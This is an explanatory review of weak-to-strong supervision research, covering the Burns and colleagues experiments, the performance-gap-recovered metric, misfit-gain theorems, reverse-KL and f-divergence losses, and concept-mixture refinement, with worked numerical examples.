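# Weak-to-strong supervision: what a weak supervisor must capture to train a stronger model

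## What is weak-to-strong supervision, and what does the supervisor have to cover?

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a more capable machine-learning model on labels, ratings or other signals from a less capable one. The less capable model is the *weak supervisor* (many papers write "teacher"), and the more capable one is the *strong student*. Engineers more often do the reverse, training a small model to reproduce a large model's answers at lower cost. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, began studying weak-to-strong supervision because people may eventually be in the weak supervisor's position.

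### People as weak supervisors

In pretraining, a language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training, then adjusts this "base" model towards the behaviour people want. One standard fine-tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which response they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF works only if people can tell a good response from a bad one.

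*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that gave the subject its name and its standard experiment, describes a case where people could not supervise a model adequately. An assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, and human reviewers cannot reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives much the same example, which was less hypothetical by then because models were already writing vast amounts of code. Reviewers in this position will still give ratings, but some will be wrong, and training rewards the model for matching those too.

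Nobody can test this situation directly, because scoring a model that had surpassed its human raters would require correct answers that, by assumption, no human can supply. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), proposes a substitute test. A small model stands in for the human and a large model, the student, stands in for the future system, on a task for which the researchers have the correct answers. They withhold those answers from the student and use them to measure how well it did.

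A student might outperform a weaker supervisor because a pretrained model already has most of the abilities in question. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also computes something close to whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor has to indicate which of the student's existing abilities people want, rather than teach the task, and an imperfect signal might be enough for that. However, training also pushes the student to match the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, which could leave it only as good as its supervisor.

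### The experiment with three models

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. For each task, they made a weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small model on correct labels for half of the training data. They kept its predictions on the other half, errors included, as the *weak labels*, then fine-tuned a large model on them to get the strong student. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, and that version's score on held-out test questions is the *ceiling*.

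The three scores combine into one number, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 percent of the test questions correctly, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent. The student has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

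PGR is a ratio, so a student with a higher PGR can still make more mistakes. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6 percent accuracy, to supervise two newer vision models that had learned from images without labels. The larger model reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9 percent, a PGR of 41.5 percent. The smaller one reached only 60.7 percent, but its ceiling was 63.7 percent, so its PGR was higher, at 57.8 percent. PGR is also an average over the test set, so two students with the same PGR can fail on quite different inputs.

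### What Burns and colleagues found

The main experiments covered three settings, and the results differed a good deal between them.

| Setting | What the model predicts | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What raised PGR most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no answers on ethics, common sense, sentiment and the like | Above 20% even across very large gaps; often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
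| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% across some small gaps | PGR falls | Bootstrapping |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two responses a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low | Extra fine-tuning on the dialogue text, without preference labels |

Surprisingly, students beat their supervisors in almost every case. But the results were worst in reward modelling, the one setting of the three that developers use to align assistants. The 2023 paper concluded that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without further work. In the conference version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) softened "will likely" to "may".

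The *confidence loss* gives the student's own prediction some weight in the training target. Suppose the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.3 to an answer being correct, and the student assigns 0.9. The method rounds the student's figure up to 1. With a weight of 0.75 on the student, the new target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the target favours "correct" even though the supervisor's label favoured "incorrect". Burns and colleagues used a weight of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They phased it in over the first fifth of training so that the student would learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions began to override them. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The method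 also rounds up a fixed share of the answers in each batch (half, when the two answers are equally common), which is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

*Bootstrapping* replaces one large step with several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which labels fresh data for the next, until the strong student is trained. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes. Bootstrapping clearly helped in chess, especially for the largest students. PGR there had been high across small gaps between supervisor and student but low across large ones. In preliminary runs on the language tasks it helped only a little, and in reward modelling it didn't help at all.

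Fine-tuning the student first on the text of the dialogues and responses, without people's preferences between them, did help in reward modelling. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training. This fits the idea that the supervisor's task is easier when the student already represents the relevant distinctions prominently. None of the methods worked in all three settings.

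Later experiments have confirmed some of these findings and superseded others. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) gradually weakened the AlexNet supervisor and found that PGR fell steadily as the gap to the student widened, which is closer to the pattern for chess than for language. Preference data remained hard for earlier methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a best PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning those methods by hand. AI agents searching for new methods then reached 0.97 on the same dataset.

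### Features, the student's class and the convex hull

A *feature* is a quantity that a model computes from an input and can base its answer on. For a film review, it might be how often the word "incredible" appears or, in a better model, something that tracks whether the reviewer is being sarcastic. A model's features together form its *representation*. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) place the main difference between weak and strong models in their representations. They compare the strong model to a person who already speaks several languages and is now learning Italian. That person can combine patterns from Spanish and French that someone who speaks only English doesn't have.

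The *student's class* is the set of functions that the student can reach in fine-tuning. If developers adjust only the last layer of the network, every function in the class is a weighted sum of the features in the layer below. If they adjust the whole network, the features can also change, so the class is larger. Burns and colleagues trained models with correct labels on a group of language tasks and got an average accuracy of 72 percent when they trained only a last layer, compared with 82 percent when they fine-tuned the whole model.

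The *convex hull* of a set of models is the set of all their weighted averages, with no negative weights and the weights adding up to one. For example, a spam filter that judges two emails can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the probability it gives that email A is spam on the horizontal axis and the probability for email B on the vertical axis. If three filters are at (0.2, 0.8), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.9), their convex hull is the triangle with those points as its corners, including the interior. An equal mix of the first two filters is at (0.4, 0.6). A filter at (0.1, 0.1), which passes both emails as harmless, is outside the triangle, so no mixture of the three can produce it. Real models answer far more than two questions, so the graph would need far more than two dimensions, but the idea is the same.

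A set is *convex* if it contains every such weighted average of its members. The weighted sums that a last layer can compute form a convex set, since the average of two such sums is another one. This set is usually much bigger than the hull of a few models, because a last layer can also use negative weights and weights of any size. *Realizability* is the assumption that the student's class contains the wanted behaviour.

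### Three requirements

In the experiments, students regularly got questions right that their supervisors got wrong. This suggests that a weak supervisor can "cover" a strong model's behaviour without having a weaker version of every ability the student should have. Covering it does require three other conditions, any one of which can fail while the other two hold.

**The student must be able to represent the wanted behaviour.** A student that only counts words, ignoring their order, cannot tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", however good its labels are. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this formally for a simple kind of student, whose error splits into a part that comes from the supervisors and a floor that would remain even if every label were correct. PGR does not detect this failure, because when the student cannot represent the wanted behaviour, the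 ceiling drops along with the student's score. A student can therefore recover the whole gap and still behave badly.

**The weak signal must single that behaviour out.** Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, wanted GPT-3.5 to answer questions in the voice of a pirate, and took their training examples from Falcon 7B, a much weaker model. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in good pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. Falcon got the style right, as the supervisor had to, but its answers fit "answer as Falcon would, as a pirate" just as well as "answer correctly, as a pirate". After GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on those answers, it responded to a request for words that rhyme with "instruct" by restating the request in pirate talk and gave no rhymes, although the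 original GPT-3.5 had answered the question easily.

Which description the student follows depends heavily on how easily it can reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this by building supervisors that used only some of the student's own features, so that the student could copy every error exactly, and the students hardly improved on their supervisors. They then randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as those supervisors. Students trained on these did far better than the labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's answer to every question, which made copying trivial, and average PGR under plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

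This affects how far the encouraging results carry over to human supervisors. In the main experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Those students had no particular training in predicting a small language model's mistakes, but a future model pretrained on a great deal of human writing may predict human mistakes very well. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiment and the real problem, and it suggests that their PGR figures are optimistic.

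A supervisor may give no useful labels for some inputs, so the student has to apply what it learned from the others. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately crude supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A word-counting student can match this keyword rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but it then learns nothing about any other review. A student trained on the same labelled reviews, but starting from a pretrained representation of whole sentences, does better than the rule on the reviews the rule labels and reasonably well on the ones it skips.

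A good representation does not guarantee that training on easy examples will help with hard ones. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct solutions as labels. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones, rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse. Label errors can't explain this, because the labels were correct. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full test set, so how far labels generalize has to be tested on each task.

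### Hull arguments and coverage arguments

Two lines of theory concern different requirements, though both seem to be about covering and readers can easily mistake them for rival answers to one question.

Convex-hull arguments are about what the student can represent. Somerstep and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a mixture of *latent concepts*, which are ways it can already behave, such as different personas. They assume that the wanted behaviour lies in the convex hull of those concepts. If it does, the weak labels only have to indicate which concept people want, and Falcon's error about John Wayne need not matter. The hull is made of the strong model's concepts, so the argument does not require that a mixture of weak supervisors could reproduce the strong behaviour, and normally none could. Charikar and colleagues also assume convexity, in their case of the student's class, and prove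 that under realizability the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount they still disagree. Their theorem draws the labelled inputs from the same distribution as the inputs on which the student is judged, so it does not address inputs from outside that distribution.

Coverage arguments address that question. *Input coverage* is the share and kind of inputs on which the supervisor gives a usable label, and Lang and colleagues study when a student that does well on those inputs will also do well on the others. A wide hull is not enough to ensure this, since the chess puzzles show that a model may be capable of the right behaviour and still not extend it from easy cases to hard ones. Even with full coverage, the student also needs a suitable representation. A student that only counts words cannot tell who bit whom, even if the supervisor labels every sentence about dogs and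 men.

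## How can a student beat the supervisor whose labels it copies?

A student can improve on its supervisor's labels only if it disagrees with some of them and most of those are wrong. Charikar and colleagues analysed a case where this happens because the student lacks the features to reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes.

### A supervisor that mixes up two features

Suppose a model grades essays, and the correct grade is x1, the quality of the writing. A second quantity, u, measures how neat the handwriting is. The two are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The weak supervisor can't separate them, because its only feature is the blend 0.8 x1 + 0.6 u. Training it on correct grades only sets the number that multiplies this blend.

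The best multiplier is 0.8, so the supervisor's grades are 0.64 x1 + 0.48 u. The supervisor's error, the average squared difference from the correct grade, is (1 − 0.64)² + 0.48² = 0.1296 + 0.2304 = 0.36.

The student has x1 among its features but nothing that tracks u. The closest it can get to the supervisor's grades is 0.64 x1, however many of them it trains on. The *misfit*, the disagreement that remains between the trained student and the weak labels, is 0.48² = 0.2304. The student's error is (1 − 0.64)² = 0.1296, and the supervisor's is 0.36. The student's gain over the supervisor is therefore 0.36 − 0.1296 = 0.2304, which equals the misfit.

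The student dropped handwriting because it had no way to represent it, not because it learned that handwriting was irrelevant. It kept the supervisor's other mistake, giving quality too little weight. The 0.1296 the student reproduces is *inherited error*, and the 0.2304 it cannot reproduce is *filtered error*.

### The misfit theorem and its proof

Charikar and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They measure error by squared differences and assume that the student's function class is convex, that it contains the true function (realizability), and that the student finds the best fit to the weak labels within that class. The supervisor can be any function.

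Write t for the truth, w for the supervisor's function and s for the trained student's. Let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between two functions a and b over the inputs. The theorem is:

d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)

In words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The proof has four steps.

1. Training picks the member of the student's class that is closest to w, and that member is s. By realizability, t is in the class too.
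2. Move a small fraction a of the way from s towards t, to the function s + a(t − s). This is a weighted average of s and t, so by convexity it is also in the class. It therefore can't be closer to w than s is.
3. Write E[…] for an average over inputs. The squared distance from the new function to w is d(s, w) + 2a·E[(t − s)(s − w)] + a²·d(s, t). By step 2 this is at least d(s, w), so the last two terms add up to zero or more. Dividing them by a and letting a shrink to zero leaves E[(t − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0.
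4. Since t − w = (t − s) + (s − w), squaring and averaging gives d(w, t) = d(s, t) + d(s, w) + 2·E[(t − s)(s − w)]. By step 3 the last term is not negative, so d(w, t) ≥ d(s, t) + d(s, w), which rearranges to the theorem.

This is the inequality form of Pythagoras's theorem. The functions w, s and t form a triangle whose angle at s is at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from w to t is at least the squared distance from w to s plus the squared distance from s to t.

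When the student's class contains every weighted sum of its features, the angle is a right angle and the gain equals the misfit, as in the essay example. If the class limits the weights to a range, the gain can be larger than the misfit. For example, if the student's weight on x1 had to lie between 0.9 and 1.5, the best fit would be 0.9 x1. The misfit would then be 0.26² + 0.2304 = 0.298, while the student's error would be 0.01 and its gain 0.35.

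### What happens when the assumptions change

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gain will be large, and it depends heavily on realizability. Two changes to the essay example show this.

| Correct grade | Student's features | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | 0.36 | 0.1296 | 0.2304 | 0.2304 |
| x1 | x1 and u | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 + 0.5 u | x1 | 0.04 | 0.2644 | 0.4356 | −0.2244 |

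In the middle row, the student has gained a feature for handwriting. This lets it copy the supervisor's grades exactly, so it makes all of the supervisor's mistakes and ends up worse than the student with fewer features. Every assumption of the theorem still holds, but the guaranteed gain is zero.

In the bottom row, handwriting counts towards the correct grade. The supervisor's best multiplier is now 1.1, which gives a quite accurate 0.88 x1 + 0.66 u. The student again drops u, which is now a mistake, so it does far worse than its supervisor even though the misfit is larger than before.

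Li and Cai give an exact formula for the gain of a student whose class consists of all weighted sums of fixed features. The gain equals the filtered error minus the error the student would have even if trained on correct labels. In the bottom row, the supervisor's weight on u is off by 0.16, so the filtered error is 0.16² = 0.0256. Even with correct labels, the student would miss 0.5 u, an error of 0.25. The gain is therefore 0.0256 − 0.25 = −0.2244. So a large misfit can mean that the student has discarded either noise or correct information from the supervisor's labels.

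Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can only approximate the truth and see only a limited number of weak labels. Let ε be the error of the best function in the student's class, n the number of weak labels and C a measure of how complex the class is. If all outputs are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

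The O(…) terms leave out constant factors. All three shrink slowly to zero as the student's class improves and the number of labels grows. Because of the fourth root, halving the sampling terms takes 16 times as many labels. The square root also makes a small ε matter. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which is comparable to the misfits in the essay example. For the bottom row of the table, the inequality behind the √ε term allows a student error of up to 0.42, about ten times the supervisor's.

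### Does gain track misfit in practice?

In their synthetic experiments, Charikar and colleagues used a randomly initialised five-layer network to turn 8 inputs into 16 true features. The student's features came from an eight-layer network and the supervisor's from a two-layer one, both pretrained on 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each. They then froze the features and trained only a last layer on each of 100 new tasks. The gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. This also held when they gave the student the true features, and when they made both sets of features by adding noise to the true network, with more noise for the supervisor.

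They repeated the test with models that predict properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The supervisors were two-layer networks pretrained for only two epochs. The student tended to gain more from supervisors with which it had a larger misfit, but the numbers fit the theorem less well than in the synthetic tests. On one solubility dataset, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was negative for four of the eight supervisors. A squared error can't be negative, so the simple theorem's assumptions failed there. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the student's error with the widest supervisor was 1.07, above the predicted maximum of 0.90.

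In the most informative test, the researchers swapped the two models so that the one with better features supervised the one with worse features. The change in the student's error still matched the misfit, but the error rose instead of falling. The same thing happened without a swap when the researchers cut pretraining to 5 tasks with 250 examples each. With so little data, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one and lost accuracy when trained on the smaller network's labels. The student therefore needs better features than its supervisor, and a larger network doesn't always have them.

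### Extending the theorem to classification

The theorem covers predictions of a quantity, whereas most weak-to-strong experiments involve choosing between answers. Developers usually train classifiers with *cross-entropy*, which penalises a model more the lower the probability it gives the labelled answer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification, using the fact that the Pythagorean inequality also holds for a family of error measures called *Bregman divergences*.

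To construct a Bregman divergence, take a bowl-shaped function ψ, draw its tangent at y, and measure how far ψ lies above that tangent at x:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

If ψ(x) = x², this works out to (x − y)², the squared error. If ψ(x) = x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), it becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two yes-or-no predictions p and q:

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

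A model's cross-entropy on the true answers equals its KL divergence from the truth plus a term that is the same for every model, so the theorem also holds for cross-entropy. Under convexity and realizability, the student's cross-entropy is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is now KL(student‖supervisor).

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Ordinary training minimises KL(supervisor‖student), but the theorem requires minimising KL(student‖supervisor), the *reverse* KL. Suppose a student's features can't distinguish two emails, so it has to give both the same probability of being spam. If the supervisor gives them 0.99 and 0.5, ordinary training leads the student to the average, 0.745. Reverse KL averages the log-odds instead, which gives about 0.91, closer to the supervisor's confident answer. This helps if the supervisor is usually right when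 it is confident, but hurts otherwise.

### Averages of several heads

Convexity is also a problem for classifiers. A common choice is a logistic head, an output layer that computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a probability along an S-shaped curve. The set of logistic heads is not convex, because the average of two S-curves usually isn't an S-curve. For example, if one rises at 0 and the other at 10, their average has a flat step halfway up, which no single logistic head can produce.

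Mulgund and Pabbaraju's solution is to train the student as a weighted average of k heads on the same frozen features. With enough heads, such averages can reach everything in the convex hull of the original class, but this could take one more head than there are possible inputs, which is far too many. They proved that with k heads the misfit bound holds up to an error of order 1/√k, as long as the heads don't give extreme probabilities too readily. With c possible answers the error is of order √(c/k), so a task with 100 times as many answers needs 100 times as many heads for the same precision.

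They tested this with k = 100. On synthetic data the gain matched the misfit closely, though less so with 100 possible answers than with two. On four language datasets, they used the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise three larger ones. Larger students had greater misfit and lower test loss. They found the same pattern when AlexNet supervised two newer vision models, and the larger of these beat the 64.2 percent that Burns and colleagues had reported for the same pair. But the theorem is about loss and doesn't guarantee that accuracy will improve.

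On these real datasets the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the theorem. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspected that realizability was failing, since even students trained on correct labels had substantial test loss. When they replaced the true answers in the evaluation with the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels, gain and misfit agreed much better. This supports their explanation but narrows the practical meaning of the theorem, because misfit measures how far the student has moved towards the best it can do with its own features, which may still be some way from the truth.

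### Do reversed losses help?

In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved the reverse-KL theorem. They also tested the reverse-KL loss on reward modelling, where Burns and colleagues had found the weakest results. They paired GPT-2 models of different sizes on two datasets, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, and reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 comparisons. With larger models from the Qwen2.5 family, the reversed losses still did better, but by at most 0.7 percentage points.

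The differences were larger when the researchers corrupted the weak labels. In one pairing, after they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30 percent of the training pairs, accuracy was 81.7 percent with ordinary KL and 90.0 percent with reverse KL. With half the pairs swapped, reverse KL did worse, at 45.4 percent against 54.0 percent for ordinary KL. Each result came from a single run, and randomly swapped labels are easier to overcome than a supervisor's consistent mistakes.

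The KL divergence is also one of the *f-divergences*, which compare two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they give to each answer. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, tried six of them on the same two datasets. With clean weak labels, most did about as well as cross-entropy, and the two that contain the reverse KL were the most likely to beat it. When the researchers flipped 10 to 40 percent of the labels, the squared Hellinger distance was the most robust. It compares the square roots of the probabilities and has an upper limit, so no single confident error can dominate training. The researchers fine-tuned every weight in the student, so its class was not convex and the misfit theorem did not apply. The results are therefore more a reason to try other losses than evidence for the theorem.

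### An account without convexity

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped the assumptions of convexity and realizability. They treat the supervisor as one of many that the same training procedure could have produced from different data. For a given trained student, they average the predictions of the supervisors that could have led to it, weighting each supervisor by how likely it is given that student. They call this average the "posterior mean teacher".

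Suppose the correct value for some input is 5, and two equally likely supervisors predict 4 and 8. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. A student that predicts their mean, 6, has a squared error of 1, so its expected gain is 5 − 1 = 4. Its squared disagreement with each supervisor is also 4, so gain equals misfit again. The student has removed the part of the error that varies between supervisors, but it is still off by 1 because the supervisors' average prediction is too high.

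If the student doesn't match this average, the bound gains an extra term. For squared error, the term is twice the square root of the product of the student's error and its mean squared distance from the average. Nobody can directly check whether the student matches the average, because training normally produces one supervisor and the average is over all the supervisors it could have produced.

Xu and colleagues worked out one case, a form of linear regression in which the student is much wider than the supervisor. The student does converge to the average there, and the misfit approaches B(1 − r), where B is the variance of the supervisor's weights and r is the number of weak labels divided by the number of those weights. The supervisor is mostly noise, and the student gains because it has too few labels to learn all of that noise. As r approaches 1, both the misfit and the gain disappear.

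They also approximated the average by fine-tuning several copies of a supervisor on separate data and combining their predictions. Students trained on the combined labels had a lower test loss than students trained on one supervisor's labels, mainly because the combined labels varied less. Averaging does not correct errors that all the supervisors share, so it is less useful with human supervisors, who often make the same mistakes.

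### Should a strong enough student simply mimic its supervisor?

In every version of the argument, a student that matches its supervisor exactly gains nothing. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that if the supervisor's function lies in the student's class, the best fit is the supervisor itself. Yao, Xu and colleagues proved a related limit for f-divergences without assuming convexity. The difference between the student's error and the supervisor's is at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, so a student that fits unlimited weak labels perfectly performs the same as the supervisor.

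This is a problem for a method meant to work with ever stronger students. A more capable model can usually compute more functions, and at some point these should include whatever its supervisor computes, including the mistakes. In Bayesian terms, if the student gives any probability to the hypothesis that the labels are what this supervisor would write, enough labels will make it nearly certain that they are. The gains in today's experiments might then appear only while the student is strong enough to do the task better than its supervisor but not yet strong enough to imitate the supervisor well.

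Imitation can be harder than it looks, though. Suppose a weak model produces each label by picking at random between two hypotheses, "this coin always lands heads" and "this coin always lands tails". The labels will be a mixture of heads and tails. A student that has both hypotheses, but no hypothesis of a fair coin, can't reproduce them. So the student may have to be much stronger than the supervisor before it can copy it. Burns and colleagues note a similar finding from earlier work on training one model to copy another, where students often fail to match a teacher's predictions even when they have the capacity to do so. This delays the problem, but a strong enough student could still learn to copy the supervisor's errors.

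A student capable of copying its supervisor can also beat it when there are too few labels to make an exact copy. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied linear regression in which the student and supervisor use the same features and training rule, and both fit their training data perfectly. The student still beats the supervisor when the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. With too few labels it learns too little of the signal, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's noise. Once there are as many labels as coefficients, the labels determine the supervisor's function and the student becomes an exact copy. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite large distillation experiments in which adding more labels from a weaker language model eventually reduced the gain towards zero, even when the student was much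 more capable than the supervisor.

Stopping training early works in a similar way. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that the student's error can scale as the square of the supervisor's in *random-feature networks*, where only the last layer learns. A tenfold reduction in the supervisor's error would then reduce the student's a hundredfold. For other stopping times and other targets, the improvement is smaller or absent. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies a student that also learns its own features and proves that, with plenty of data, stopping at the right moment lets it fit all the correctly labelled training examples and generalize better than its supervisor. With little data, a student that fits every weak label may do well or badly on new inputs.

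Without correct labels, it is difficult to know when to stop training the student. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues combined early stopping with extra fine-tuning on the dialogue text and reached a PGR of roughly 30 to 40 percent, but they used correct labels to choose the stopping point. They call this "cheating" because those labels would not exist in the real problem.

A more principled response is to limit the weak labels' total influence on the student. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the student treats each label as an observed fact. It could instead treat each label as a hint that raises the odds of an answer, and give later hints less and less weight. If every label doubled the odds of the hypothesis that best predicts the supervisor, ten labels would multiply them by 1,024, and the labels would soon overwhelm any prior preference for a better hypothesis. If the first label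 multiplied the odds by 2, the second by √2, the third by the fourth root of 2, and so on, all the labels together could never multiply them by more than 4, so the student's prior knowledge would keep its influence however many labels arrived.

This keeps even an arbitrarily strong student from sliding into mimicry, which none of the misfit theorems does. It is so far only a sketch, and it leaves open how large the total should be. If the total is too small, the student won't learn what people want, and if it is too large, the student will copy the supervisor's mistakes. The right amount depends on how trustworthy the supervisor is, which can't be determined from the weak labels alone. A limit also weakens every lesson from the supervisor equally, so the student's prior knowledge has to be good enough to favour the correct ones.

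## Must the strong model already contain the wanted behaviour?

A strong model's prior knowledge can correct its supervisor's mistakes only if that knowledge includes something close to the behaviour people want. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper with the pirate experiment, models this condition mathematically. It treats the strong model as a mixture of latent concepts, such as a plain assistant and a pirate. The strong model answers a prompt as if it first drew one concept at random and then responded as that concept would.

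Aligning the strong model then means changing only the probabilities of its concepts. Suppose it starts with probability 0.9 on the plain assistant concept and 0.1 on the pirate concept, and people want a pirate who gets facts right. The weak supervisor always answers as a pirate but makes factual errors, as Falcon did when it named John Wayne. The target is a weighted average of the strong model's concepts, with all the weight on the pirate, so it lies in their convex hull.

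### Fine-tuning compared with projection

Suppose each answer is scored for pirate style and factual error. The strong model's plain assistant is at (0, 0), and its pirate, the target, is at (4, 0). Their hull is the line segment between these points, where factual error is always zero. The student starts as the plain assistant with probability 0.9 and the pirate with probability 0.1, so its average answer is at (0.4, 0). The supervisor's average answer is at (3, 3), which is a fairly convincing pirate that gets many facts wrong.

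Somerstep and colleagues model plain fine-tuning as fitting the weak labels with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The result is a compromise, some fraction γ of the way from the student's starting point to the weak labels. Let S be the squared error of the original student and W the squared error of the weak labels. If the wrong concepts are unrelated (mathematically, orthogonal) to the wanted one and to the supervisor's version of it, the student's squared error is at least

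γ²W + (1 − γ)²S

The student copies the supervisor's mistakes when γ is near 1 and keeps its old persona when γ is near 0, and no value of γ makes both terms zero.

*Projection* instead replaces the weak labels with the closest point in the hull.

| Student's average answer | Pirate style | Factual error | Squared distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0 | 12.96 |
| Exact copy of the supervisor | 3 | 3 | 10 |
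| Best compromise (γ ≈ 0.59) | 1.94 | 1.78 | 7.40 |
| Projection onto the hull | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Projection removes the factual error, because no mixture of the strong model's concepts makes factual errors. It leaves the shortfall in style, because the hull includes mixtures that speak only partly like a pirate. In general, projection keeps only the part of the supervisor's error that points along the hull. If the errors are random, that part is small. With 5 concepts and 1,000 weak labels, the hull has four independent directions, so projection leaves at most about 4/1,000 of the noise.

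The misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues, in which fitting the weak labels helps, uses the same geometry as this result, but its student can reach a different set of functions. This explains the apparent conflict between the two. In the essay example, the student had no feature for handwriting, so fine-tuning filtered out that mistake. Somerstep and colleagues use a student that can reach any weighted sum of its inputs. Their supervisor's function is also such a sum, so the student can copy it exactly, the misfit is zero and nothing is filtered. Restricting the student to the hull restores the filtering. Their lower bound also doesn't rule out a gain. In the table, the best compromise beats the supervisor but is still far from the target.

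### Refinement with in-context examples

Nobody can list all the concepts in a real language model, so developers can't compute this projection directly. Somerstep and colleagues propose *refinement* instead. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

1. Take one training question and set aside the supervisor's answer to it.
2. Write a prompt with several of the supervisor's answers to other questions (five in the pirate experiment), followed by this question.
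3. Let the strong model answer, without changing its weights, and keep this answer as the new label.
4. Do this for every question, then fine-tune the strong model on the new labels.

When the researchers did this for the question about Billy the Kid, GPT-3.5 replied in pirate style that Paul Newman played the part. After fine-tuning on such answers, it could also list words that rhyme with "instruct", which it had failed to do after training on Falcon's own answers.

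In refinement, the strong model infers the concept from the weak examples. Suppose it gives the pirate a prior probability of 0.1, so the odds are 1 to 9, and each weak example favours the pirate over the plain assistant by 4 to 1. Three independent examples multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which makes them 64 to 9, a probability of 64/73, or about 0.88. Five examples raise the probability to about 0.99.

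The supervisor's factual errors need not affect this calculation. Suppose the pirate would use Falcon's wording with probability 0.8 and the plain assistant with probability 0.2, while either would wrongly name John Wayne with probability 0.01. The ratio is (0.8 × 0.01) to (0.2 × 0.01), which is still 4 to 1 because the error is equally unlikely under both concepts and its probability cancels.

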